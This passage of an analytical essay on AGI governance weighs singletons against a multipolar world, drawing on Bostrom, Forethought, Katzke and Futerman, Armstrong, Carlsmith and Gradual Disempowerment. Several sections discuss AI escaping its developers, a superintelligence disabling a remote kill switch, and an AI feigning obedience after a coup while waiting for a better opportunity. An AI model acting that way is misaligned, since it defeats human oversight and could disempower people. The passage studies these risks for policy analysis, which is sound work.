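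*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) is more favourable to companies. Bostrom proposes that one or more firms develop AGI under government regulation, with shares that people and governments around the world can buy. He argues that such a firm could represent humanity better than a project run by one country. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American government project would exclude everyone else from ownership and influence, even if it remained under democratic control at home. He also points out that Congress had very little oversight of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman didn't know about it until he became president.

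Bostrom compares the two models by their Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Global stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in AGI and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, so the open company is more equal by this measure.

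The result changes if we ask how small a group could control each project. A majority of Americans is about 2.1% of the world's population. But the richest 1% own almost half of global wealth and an even larger share of stocks. If the company's shares were distributed the same way and each carried one vote, little more than the richest 1% could outvote everyone else. Bostrom also allows for shares with extra votes, and his illustration includes a class with 1,000 votes per share that could go to founders. If that class made up 1% of all shares and the rest had one vote each, its holders would have about 91% of the votes. He says voting rights should ideally be widespread, but they would have to be much more widespread than wealth is now for the company to be a good guardian of humanity's interests.

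A democratic state has more experience controlling political power. It has courts and elections, and its citizens generally accept its right to govern them. But no democracy has had to control officials who could gain the means to defeat the entire country within a few months. Foreigners would also have no vote, so a state accountable to its own people could still be a dictatorship for everyone else.

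In a coalition, each government could resist another that tried to take over. Forethought's note illustrates this with a model in which a democratic leader has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If four leaders would all have to go along with a takeover, the chance that all four have such impulses is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders turn authoritarian independently, but a war or depression could affect all four countries at once. If there were a 5% chance of a crisis that turned all four leaders authoritarian, the total risk would be over 5%. The model also assumes that no member could take over alone, which might be false if most of the computers were on one member's territory.

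An AI that no human controls could come to power by escaping from its developers, or because people deliberately gave it authority and kept no way to take it back. It might be more capable than any government, but nobody could hold it to account. Its aims would depend on how well its designers had specified them and on whether training had produced those aims or only similar ones. An AI with excellent aims would still rule better than a human sadist, but if nobody had reliably chosen its aims, a good result would be largely luck.

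### How a singleton might form

In one route Bostrom describes, states gradually agree to create a singleton. Existing governments would probably control it, with the most power going to those whose refusal could block the agreement. This route avoids a war, but it could take so long that a disaster happened first. Negotiators might also have to promise dictators that the new authority would protect their rule. In that case, some peoples would not have consented to the singleton even though their governments had.

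Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares a coalition with a project led by the United Nations. The coalition would be more feasible and would make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries, but it would have less legitimacy. It would also be less likely to include China, and leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict. So the states most willing to join may not be the ones whose absence would be most dangerous.

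A catastrophe could make governments agree faster, and its survivors might give lasting power to whichever states came out of it strongest. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, were leading members of the alliance that won the Second World War, and they still have their vetoes. One drawback of this route is the destruction the catastrophe would cause. Another is that people in an emergency may accept powers they would otherwise reject, and design an authority that is good at preventing the last disaster but poorly suited to the next.

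If a singleton arose by conquest, the conqueror and whoever commanded its forces would control it. Conquest favours people willing to kill to get their way, which is a bad sign about their aims, though a fairly decent state might also conquer others for fear that a worse one would do so first. Bostrom sees a danger in using force against powerful opponents, and it would be especially serious today because some of them would have nuclear weapons.

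If values converged, nobody in particular would have to be in control. Everyone who shared the values would help maintain the order, with little need for violence. But people who disagreed would have no powerful allies, and if the shared values were mistaken, there might be hardly anyone left to point this out. It also matters why values converged. If people had argued freely for centuries, their agreement might be some evidence that they were right, but if a government had used propaganda or mind control, the people who ran that programme would really be in control.

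A technological lead could give control to whoever ran the leading project, perhaps without a war. The main harm might come earlier, as rivals raced to get the lead or tried to stop one another. This race most clearly illustrates Bostrom's point that preventing a singleton can also be harmful and risky. A state that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage could bomb the rival's data centres, but this might start the war that everyone wanted to avoid. If the rival's project is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is meant to benefit everyone or only its creators, so even a project with good aims might provoke an attack.

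Whether a singleton created in advance would share benefits more fairly, as Bostrom hopes, depends on how early the parties agree. The earlier race for 100 units, in which *r* units bring a benefit of √*r*, shows why if we limit it to two states. If one state has a 60% chance of winning everything, its expected benefit is 0.6 × √100 = 6, the same as from a guaranteed 36 units. Its rival's expected benefit is 4, the same as from a guaranteed 16 units, so both could gain from an equal split. But if the leader's chance rises to 90%, it will refuse anything below 81 units, while its rival should accept just over 1. An agreement is still possible, but it can no longer be close to equal.

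### The race for a decisive lead

Some people argue that the United States must develop superintelligence before China, because whoever gets it first will have a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premise about military advantage for the sake of argument and tries to show that it makes racing irrational.

They argue first that a race could lead to war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, nuclear-armed rivals would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. They might also steal the project's research to keep pace. Better security would make theft harder, but it would give rivals more reason to attack.

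The second danger is that a project could lose control of its AI, which would be terrible if the AI could defeat every army in the world. The project could gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improved very quickly, since rivals would otherwise have time to catch up or intervene. Rapid improvement would also leave little time to develop new methods of control, and a race would give the project a reason to devote fewer resources to them.

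Even a project that avoided both dangers could destroy democracy in the United States, and with it the values Americans had raced to defend. The few people who controlled the superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup far more likely. Katzke and Futerman add that a race would require speed and secrecy, so the public would have little chance to decide how to prevent this.

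They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back too. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual way, their table swaps the last two payoffs, but then each state would do best to hold back whatever the other did, and there would be no dilemma.) In the earlier arms-race example, by contrast, each state did better by arming whatever the other did.

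If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much leaders value winning alone. If a state's leaders think they can control superintelligence and would be safe from attack, they might value winning alone at 12. Racing is then better whatever the other state does, and the trust dilemma becomes an ordinary arms race. So the conclusion holds only if the leaders themselves believe in the dangers, and they may be the people least inclined to worry about having too much power.

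Leaders who accept the dangers might still race if they don't trust their rivals. In one of the paper's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. If inspections cut the risk of China building superintelligence to below 10%, the United States would hold back.

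It is hard to know whether inspectors could do this. Arms treaties work best when the banned activity looks different from civilian work and inspectors can check for it without learning other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet these conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They concede that this may change if developers can spread training across many places or use much less computing power. The companies closest to building superintelligence also sell ordinary AI products, so inspectors who found a huge data centre might not know what it was for.

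### From the first AGI project to a world government

In its note on AGI and world government, Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone having planned it:

1. The project has to decide whose instructions its AGI will follow. The obvious choice is its own governing board, at least where the AGI's written principles are unclear or someone wants to change them.
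2. If there is a large enough intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, the AGI soon leads to superintelligence.
3. Unless others act quickly, this gives the project a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
4. So the project decides what happens to the world next.

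The project might choose to give its power away, for instance by publishing its AI models. The first step assumes that researchers have solved the problem of making AGI follow instructions. If they haven't, the board may control nothing. The second and third steps depend on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much the project needs outsiders such as chip makers. Forethought says that nobody knows these things yet, but that we can't rule out a very fast, long and concentrated explosion.

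A project's chance of becoming a world government also depends on what kind of project it is. A company is the least likely to become one, because its own government has far more force and could take it over. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, unless it shared its technology. A coalition would be the hardest to stop, because it might contain the whole chip supply chain and have fewer powerful opponents.

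The features that protect a coalition against a takeover by one member also make it more likely to become a singleton, which complicates the case for a coalition. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has a 10% chance of becoming a world government and a 40% chance of being an autocracy if it does. The chance of a world autocracy is then 4%. If a coalition has a 40% chance of becoming a world government and a 5% chance of then being an autocracy, the chance of a world autocracy is only 2%. But if the coalition's chance of being an autocracy is 15% instead of 5%, the total rises to 6%, and the company is safer in this respect. Anyone who recommends a coalition must therefore be fairly confident that its members would restrain one another.

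Forethought draws several conclusions but says it holds them weakly. It claims only that the possibility of a world government makes them more attractive, not that they are best overall.

The first is that governments should lead the project. Forethought argues for this mainly because corporate governance is weak. It also expects a government to seize a successful private project anyway, but hastily and without involving other countries. But it acknowledges that governments face fewer checks than companies, so public control might concentrate power even further.

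Forethought also prefers several governments to one, and a coalition of democracies to a global democracy. The United States would probably refuse to give up enough power for a global democracy, and might go ahead alone if others insisted on one.

Forethought suggests that the arrangement should be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. People would then have time, and the help of advanced AI, to work out what a good world government would be like. Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded to run a global system of communications satellites, started with temporary rules of this kind. Forethought considers it proof that countries can build an important technology together. But Intelsat's satellites couldn't defeat its members' armies. A project that could defeat its members' armies might refuse to renegotiate when the time came, so a deadline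 protects the project's members only if they keep some means of enforcing it.

Each country in the coalition would have a fixed share of the votes, with larger countries getting more. Forethought notes that if each country had one vote instead, people in about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. It admits that fixed shares could become very unfair if populations later changed greatly.

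Finally, countries outside the coalition should receive major benefits and credible promises that it will respect their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the technology, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. Such promises are hard to make credible because nobody could punish a project with a decisive strategic advantage for breaking them. Bostrom mentions the possibility of building the hardware so that a certain number of keyholders, acting together, could disable it remotely. If any five of nine governments could switch off the computers, and some of the nine were outside the coalition, its promises would be more credible. But this would work only if the project couldn't remove the switch, and a superintelligence might well find a way to do so.

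Forethought tentatively prefers an international project to the other feasible options. Its doubts include the novelty of the arrangement, the risk of slow and poor decisions, and the risk that the project could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. The last doubt is the most serious, because the proposals are meant to prevent such a concentration of power.

### From one ruler to eight billion

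One argument for a coalition of democracies is based on how many people would have a say. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people with a say increases the number tenfold eight times over. Going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people increases it only about tenfold. Forethought concludes that avoiding autocracy matters much more than including everyone.

The arithmetic is roughly right. Forethought considers eight countries the most likely members: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Together they have about 750 million people, so including the rest of the world would multiply that number by about eleven. Starting from a hundred million, the factor would be 80, or nearly two orders of magnitude. But this way of counting needs a justification, because it treats every tenfold increase as equally important.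 Going from one ruler to ten would matter as much as going from 800 million people to eight billion.

Forethought's reason is moral diversity. When many moral views have influence, some of the people who hold them are likely to be thoughtful, and the different sides can compromise. This benefit grows quickly at first as more people share power. If 1% of people hold some important view, a single ruler probably won't hold it, but there is only about a one in 23,000 chance that nobody in a random group of a thousand does. Sharing power with the other eight billion people adds very little by this measure.

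However, if a thousand random people are nearly enough, how people are chosen matters more than how many are represented. The citizens of eight rich countries are not a random sample, and a view that is common in Nigeria or Pakistan might have almost no supporters among them. An assembly of a thousand people chosen at random from the whole world could be more diverse than an electorate of 750 million.

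Representation also protects people's interests, and for this purpose it seems more appropriate to simply count the people represented. Moving from one ruler to the coalition gives about 750 million people a say, while including everyone else would add over seven billion more. If the coalition neglected people without votes, most of humanity might be little better off than under a dictator. The claim is therefore plausible when applied to the danger of a single bad or eccentric ruler, but it greatly understates what the excluded majority could lose.

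Forethought also worries that global democracy might make authoritarian rule more likely. It reports that 64% of people in a survey of 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, against 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Pew Research Center's report on the survey, *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), gives different figures. Its median for all 24 countries is 31%, with support ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India, and it does not include the 64% figure. That figure may be an average weighted by population, since India would then count for more than a third of the total. If so, the 31% for likely members might also be correct and match Pew's median by coincidence.

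An average weighted by population is relevant to a global democracy with one vote per person, and Pew Research Center found more support for authoritarian systems in middle-income countries than in rich ones. But the survey asked people about their own country, and someone who wants a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one to rule the world. Many people also seem to approve of more than one system, since the median support in Pew's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* was 77% for representative democracy, 26% for a strong leader and 15% for military rule. When Pew asked people how to improve democracy in their country, hardly anyone suggested replacing it.

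Excluding poorer countries wouldn't remove the risk either. The United States had the highest income per person of the 24 countries, but support for a strong leader was lower in about half of the others. The United States would also be the coalition's most powerful member, so an authoritarian turn there might matter more than one in a country with few votes. The survey gives some reason for caution about global democracy, but it doesn't show that the coalition would be safe.

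### Moral public goods

The argument in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (February 2026) makes large numbers of people more important. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons but that nobody wants enough to pay for alone, such as an end to factory farming. The paper imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. They could all use their galaxies for private projects, such as simulations of themselves, or for something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a private project a thousand times as much as the same amount of the shared good.

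Acting alone, each person would choose a private project. But if they all agreed to fund the shared good, each would give up one galaxy of something they valued at 1,000 per galaxy and get a million galaxies of something they valued at 1 per galaxy, making everyone a thousand times better off by their own standards.

A more detailed example divides $100 trillion between necessities, private projects and shared goods. If a person has *x* dollars of necessities and *y* dollars of private projects, and the world has *g* dollars of shared goods, that person's utility is:

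*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

An extra dollar of private projects always adds 0.025, while an extra dollar of necessities adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches 400. So a person acting alone buys $400 of necessities and spends everything else on private projects. When ten billion people each agree to add a dollar to the shared goods, each of them gains 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05. This is twice the gain from a dollar of private projects, so they all switch to the shared goods. The table gives Forethought's three cases and adds one in which a hundred million people share the money and coordinate.

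| Who decides | Necessities | Private projects | Shared goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 100 million people together | $0.04 trillion | $99.96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

In this example, each person values private projects five billion times as much as shared goods, so at least five billion people are needed before each gains from everyone giving. With only a hundred million, each would gain much less than they gave. Moving from one ruler to a hundred million people therefore adds nothing to the shared goods, while moving on to ten billion changes almost everything. Counting orders of magnitude would lead us to expect the opposite. If people valued private projects only a thousand times as much, a little over a thousand decision-makers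 would be enough, and a coalition would easily be large enough. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible, so the example doesn't refute the earlier claim, but it does show how uncertain that claim is.

Spreading power widely is not enough unless people can coordinate. Each person would prefer the others to contribute to shared goods while they kept their own galaxy. A contract that took effect only if everyone signed would fail if one person refused, and if it needed only 90% of people, each might hold out and hope that enough others would sign. People might even change their own values so that nobody could expect them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours keeping a government, or a fairly small number of governments, that can tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for. A singleton controlled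 by its citizens could do this, but so could a few large states.

These conclusions depend on what people want. If they always spend a fixed fraction of their money on moral causes, as many seem to do now, neither coordination nor a wider spread of power makes any difference. If private wants are easy to satisfy, a dictator may do better than a group sharing power. Suppose the world has 1,000 units of resources, and each person wants one unit for themselves and values shared goods so little that they buy them only after that want is met. A dictator would then spend 999 units on shared goods, while a hundred people sharing power would spend 900.

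Forethought also describes a reason for a dictator to fund shared goods even if his private wants are unlimited. The universe may contain huge numbers of distant beings who make decisions much as he does. If so, his decision to fund a shared good is evidence that many of them will fund it too, and he would value what they produced. This would give him a reason to cooperate even without a government to tax him. But he would have to accept an unusual theory of rational choice and believe that his decisions were evidence about theirs, so it would be unwise to rely on him reasoning this way.

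People might also agree on the wrong things. Forethought gives the example of a future society that coordinates to punish wrongdoers excessively, which would be worse than if everyone had spent their money on themselves. So the case for spreading power widely is strongest if most people's moral values are reasonably good and their selfish wants are hard to satisfy. Forethought calls its conclusion tentative, which seems right.

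### Whether good controllers stay good

The value of a singleton doesn't depend entirely on who controls it at the start. Even controllers with excellent aims can change, lose their positions, or be wrong.

Power might corrupt a singleton's leaders. Leaders who no longer need anyone's support have less reason to listen to criticism, and the people around them have more reason to flatter them. Even if power changes nobody, it attracts people who want to abuse it. Suppose that 5% of possible successors would abuse the position, and that each of these is ten times as likely to win it as an honest candidate because they will do more to win. The chance that an abuser wins is then 50/(50 + 95), or about 34%. A singleton founded by good people could therefore have an abusive leader after only a few changes of leader, unless its rules for choosing leaders counteracted this.

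Controllers can also lose power to the AI they used to gain it. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who used AI to seize a country would make it very easy for the AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust it with the takeover and couldn't easily have other people control it at the same time. The commenter also thought a successful coup would bring some slight good news, since an AI that took over a country and then handed it back would seem to be doing what it was told. This is weak reassurance, because an AI with other aims might also hand power back and wait for a better opportunity.

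A change of rulers can also be an improvement. A conqueror's successors might give everyone a vote, as many states that began with conquest eventually did. How a singleton came to power matters because it affects who is in charge at first, how much damage they have done and how many enemies they have made. People who value consent for its own sake will think the origin also matters in itself. But a bad origin doesn't guarantee bad government forever unless the founders lock in their own rule.

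Good controllers might still make mistakes, such as banning a safe technology and permitting a dangerous one. Accountability would help if the public knew better, but voters can share their leaders' mistaken beliefs, and a singleton would have no foreign government to learn from.

Some of a singleton's effects hardly depend on who controls it. Nearly any controller would want to prevent a nuclear war in its own territory, and under nearly any controller people would have no outside government to flee to. A singleton's value also depends on its circumstances. The same coalition, with the same aims and constitution, might save civilisation if anyone could make a deadly plague, but be an expensive and dangerous extra layer of government if nobody could.

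## Judging a singleton before knowing which kind will form

Governments considering whether to hand their weapons to a world authority, or merge their AI projects, must decide while both good and bad singletons are still possible. They can compare these possible outcomes with the world they would otherwise have.

Let *G* be the value of a good singleton, *B* the value of a bad one and *M* the value of a multipolar world. If a step would create a singleton that has a probability *p* of being good, its expected value is *pG* + (1 − *p*)*B*. This is higher than *M* when:

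*p* > (*M* − *B*)/(*G* − *B*)

Suppose that extinction has value 0, a good singleton 100 and a multipolar world 40. If a bad singleton is as bad as extinction, *B* is 0 and the threshold is 40/100, or 40%. If it is as bad as a good one is good, *B* is −100 and the threshold is 140/200, or 70%. Two people who both think a good singleton is 60% likely could therefore disagree about the step only because they disagree about how bad a bad singleton would be.

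If *M* falls to 10, perhaps because engineered plagues have become easy to make, the threshold drops by 30 percentage points to 10% when *B* is 0, but by only 15 points to 55% when *B* is −100. The step becomes more attractive even though the singleton is no more likely to be good. The condition of the divided world therefore affects the decision less when the possible tyranny is worse.

A step might also fail to create a singleton. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success, *p* is 60%, *B* is 0 and *M* is 40. Success is worth 20 more than staying divided, so the step gains 2 on average if failure does no harm. If a failed attempt leaves the world more than about 2.2 worse off, the step isn't worth taking. This matters most for attempts by force, which could fail by starting a major war.

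A good estimate of *p* is hard to find. Caplan's 5% for a lasting world tyranny isn't one, because it is already lowered by the chance that no world government forms.

### Acceptable and despotic singletons

In *Singleton* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who writes about existential risks, proposed a way to simplify the estimate. He thought a world government would reduce most of the large risks to humanity but might become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential disaster. To compare these risks, he would class a singleton as acceptable if it governs no worse than today's developed democracies, and as despotic otherwise.

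This standard is deliberately modest. People disagree about whether a libertarian or a socialist world would be best, but nearly all would prefer a democratic singleton to a despotic one. Anyone who aims at a particular paradise must also estimate how likely the world is to reach it and how likely it is to be as good as they hope. The people keenest on a paradise are the least reliable judges of whether it would be that good. Armstrong also expected a democratic singleton to be a transitional state before AI or other radical technologies, so he thought its inefficiency would matter less in the long run.

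He looked for evidence in the ways governments have changed in the past, leaving out popular revolutions because a world tyranny with mass surveillance could probably prevent them. Some democracies have become tyrannies, as in the fascist takeovers and in several South American countries. Some despotic regimes have softened from within, and some half-democracies, such as nineteenth-century Britain, have gradually become full ones.

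Armstrong's first impressions were fairly hopeful. Dictatorships didn't seem especially stable to him. Governments seemed most likely to get worse just after a dramatic or violent change, and severe decline seemed unlikely once a system had lasted a few generations of leaders. Germany's first democracy, only about fourteen years old when Hitler took power, fits this pattern. If the pattern holds for singletons, one that formed gradually would be safer than one formed by conquest. But Armstrong called this a very informal picture and hadn't checked it systematically.

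The more serious problem is that all these governments had neighbours. Armstrong wondered whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without the example of revolutionary France, and whether the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have collapsed if their people hadn't been able to leave in large numbers. Tokugawa Japan was isolated, as were China in some periods and, in effect, the heart of the Roman Empire at times. Isolated villages resemble a society under total surveillance. But there has never been a large, isolated and recent democracy, which is the case we would most like to study.

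Armstrong also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts predict poorly and that some simple algorithms do better. He suggested building small models of how power moves through institutions, fitting them to some countries and testing them on others. This would catch some bad theories, but a model that predicts the behaviour of countries with neighbours very well could still be wrong about a government that has no neighbours.

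One commenter replied that we should get a sense of the whole range of possible singletons before deciding where to draw the line of acceptability. The range matters because the chance of getting an acceptable singleton isn't enough to tell us whether to take the gamble. Suppose *M* is 40, 60% of singletons would be acceptable, and the other 40% would be despotic and worth 0. If the acceptable ones are worth 100 on average, the gamble is worth 60, which is better than staying divided. If most are barely acceptable and the average is 45, the gamble is worth only 27, which is worse.

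Armstrong's line also differs from *M*, because he defines it by today's democracies, whereas a step towards a singleton should be compared with the future of the divided world. An acceptable singleton could be worse than that future if it is excellent, and even a mildly despotic one could be better if it is extinction. The two groups are a reasonable starting point for estimating *p*, but a decision also requires some idea of how good or bad the singletons in each group would be.

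### The value of waiting

A singleton may be impossible to undo, whereas a divided world can usually form one later. Waiting can therefore be better even when forming a singleton now passes the threshold.

Economists have studied similar choices about nature. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, considers a forest that people could clear for farming. They know what the crops would be worth, but not whether the forest contains something valuable, such as useful genes. Clearing it can't be undone, but if they wait, they might find out before they choose. In the chapter's example, waiting and then keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable, against 140 for waiting and then clearing it. If it turns out not to be valuable, keeping it is worth only 60, so they should clear it. Quasi-option value is the expected gain from waiting, compared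 with the better of committing now to clear the forest or committing now to keep it. The idea comes from 1974 papers by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and by Claude Henry.

Founding a singleton, like clearing a forest, is hard to reverse. Suppose a good singleton is worth *G* = 100, a bad one *B* = 0 and a divided world *M* = 40, with even odds that the singleton would be good. Founding it now has an expected value of 50, and committing to stay divided is worth 40. If people could learn the singleton's type by waiting, they would found it if it was good and stay divided if it was bad. Waiting would then have an expected value of half of 100 plus half of 40, or 70. The quasi-option value is the 20 by which this exceeds the value of founding it now.

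The world must survive the wait, though. If the risk of total loss during the wait is *r*, and total loss has value 0, waiting is worth 70 × (1 − *r*). This is more than 50 as long as *r* is below 2/7, or about 29%. At a constant risk of 1% a year, waiting is therefore better for up to about 33 years, and at 0.1% a year, for up to about 336 years. If *B* is −100, acting now at even odds is worth 0 on average, so waiting is better at any risk short of certain loss.

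These figures assume that people would learn the type for certain. If their best judgement were right only 80% of the time, a good singleton would be 80% likely after a favourable judgement, and the step would be worth 80. After an unfavourable one, they would stay divided and get 40. Waiting would then be worth 60, and they could accept a risk of only about 17%. If their judgement were right just 60% of the time, the step would be worth 60 after a favourable judgement and 40 after an unfavourable one. Staying divided is also worth 40, so even an unfavourable judgement would give them no reason to avoid the step, and waiting would gain them nothing over acting at once.

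As the OECD chapter says, delay brings no benefit if it can't reduce our ignorance. We could probably reduce some of our ignorance about singletons in advance, for example by testing voting rules in smaller unions or learning whether we can make AI systems follow instructions reliably. But we may only be able to learn how a government behaves after a century without rivals by living under a singleton, and by then the choice would already have been made.

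Waiting can also do harm. The chapter gives the example of global warming, where money spent on prevention may be impossible to recover, but the damage done while governments study the problem may also be impossible to reverse. Delaying a singleton carries a similar risk, because a careless group might create one first, or settlers might spread so far that no authority could unite them. Either would reduce the value of waiting, even if nobody died.

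A plan to create a singleton now and dissolve it if it turns out badly might fail when it is most needed. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a similar argument that humanity should prevent its extinction even if the future might be terrible, since later generations could always choose to end civilisation. The people in a terrible future, the post argues, would be the least likely to have the power or the will to do so. If they had both, their world probably wouldn't be so terrible.

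The same goes for dissolving a singleton. Suppose *M* is 40 and *B* is 0, and that dissolving a bad singleton restores the multipolar world unharmed. If people could dissolve 90% of bad singletons, the average value of a bad one would rise to 36, and the threshold would fall from 40% to about 6%. If they could dissolve only 10%, the threshold would fall only to 37.5%. Even if every good singleton were willing to step down, these thresholds would not change. An interim arrangement for governing AI, of the kind Forethought suggests, therefore lowers the threshold only if its deadline is enforceable.

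The post's objection also applies to waiting. Waiting is valuable only if the people who decide later can choose well and still have the power to choose. If a divided world were about to lose that power to its machines, waiting could be the irreversible choice.

### When a divided world loses control to AI

The value of a multipolar world, *M*, is an average over many possible futures. Suppose such a world is worth 50 if people keep control of their societies and 0 if they lose it permanently. *M* is then 40 if the chance of losing control is 20%, and 10 if the chance is 80%. With *B* at 0, the thresholds are 40% and 10%, so a person's view of singletons can depend largely on how they expect a multipolar world to turn out.

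Carlsmith (2021) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that the danger is nearly all humans permanently losing power, whether to one AI system or to many. People who fear an AI takeover often picture a single machine ruling the world. Staying multipolar would prevent that by definition, but humans could still lose power to many systems. Carlsmith compares our position with that of chimpanzees, who have very little say in what happens to them even though no single human or institution rules the world.

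The AI systems in Carlsmith's scenario are better than the best humans at some important tasks, such as science or military strategy. They make plans and understand how power would help carry them out. Some seek power in ways nobody intended, because their objectives are wrong. Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems sought power this way while also driving most scientific and economic growth. These systems could compete fiercely with one another and still leave people without power.

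Carlsmith distinguishes seeking power from getting it, since the systems would face human opposition, better defences than exist today, and perhaps other AI systems with different aims. He also says the comparison with chimpanzees is far from conclusive, because people can shape the AI they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to over 10%. These figures cover takeovers by one system as well as by many, so we can't simply insert them into *M*. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates his argument and notes that it can be challenged in many ways.

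People might even lose control without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because they need people's work and cooperation.
2. AI could come to do that work better and more cheaply.
3. Companies and states that kept people in charge would lose to those that didn't.
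4. These institutions would then have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to make them.
5. People could end up permanently unable to influence what happens to them.

About 60% of American national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages and with them much of their influence over what companies produce. A state that taxed AI companies instead of workers would also depend less on its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens more easily because they don't need to tax them. Automated police and soldiers would remove another check on the state, since they wouldn't refuse orders.

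Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state protected people from the economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income, people would depend on the state at the same time as the state stopped depending on them. The economy's failure would become a political problem, and companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics. This seems a good reason not to assume that institutions will keep one another in check, but it doesn't show that they can't. For example, voters might secure strong rights to an income while they still had bargaining power.

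The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people might be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the world's resources and decisions. In the absolute kind, they might be unable to afford food or energy because AI systems outbid them. *M* should be very different for these two outcomes, and it should also depend on whether people could recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic means of restoring their influence, so dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control isn't enough. A rich society that could still vote to take decisions back from its machines might be worth nearly the full 50.

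The likelihood of the permanent kind is still disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for a few decades, people would have time to notice what was happening and change their laws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both gradual change and the actions of many AI systems among the ways people could lose control, but says that current AI capabilities are still insufficient for this. So there is a reasonable case for lowering *M* somewhat, but hardly for treating the loss as the default.

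A singleton wouldn't necessarily prevent it either. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why states would hand decisions to AI: competition with other states, administrative efficiency and tighter control over officials. A singleton would remove the competition, as it could with other forms of value erosion, but not the other two reasons. A world government funded by taxes from AI companies and using automated police might neglect its citizens for the same reasons a country would.

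The forces that lower *M* may therefore lower *p* too. Suppose that without AI the chance of a good singleton is 50%, *M* is 40 and *B* is 0, so the step gains 10. If AI lowers *M* to 10 but also lowers that chance to 15%, the step gains only 5. Someone who considered only the fall in *M* would think the step gained 40.

People could also learn more about *M* before deciding. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money these systems spend without supervision. If these figures rose quickly, a long wait would look more dangerous.

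### Future people and attitudes to risk

People who agree about what each future would contain may still disagree about how good it would be. Suppose a good singleton would support a hundred times as many lives as a multipolar world, all of the same quality, and a bad one would contain only lives barely worth living. If value depends on total well-being, the multipolar world is worth 1 on a scale where the bad singleton is worth 0 and the good one 100, so forming a singleton is better if the chance of a good one is above 1%. If value depends on average well-being, the multipolar world is as good as the good singleton, so forming a singleton is worse unless a good one is certain.

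Counting total well-being doesn't always favour the step. If the bad singleton had as many inhabitants as the good one, and their lives were as bad as lives in the good one were good, *B* would be −100 and the threshold would rise from 1% to 50.5%. Some people also give suffering extra weight. If they counted it three times as heavily, *B* would be −300 and the threshold would be about 75%.

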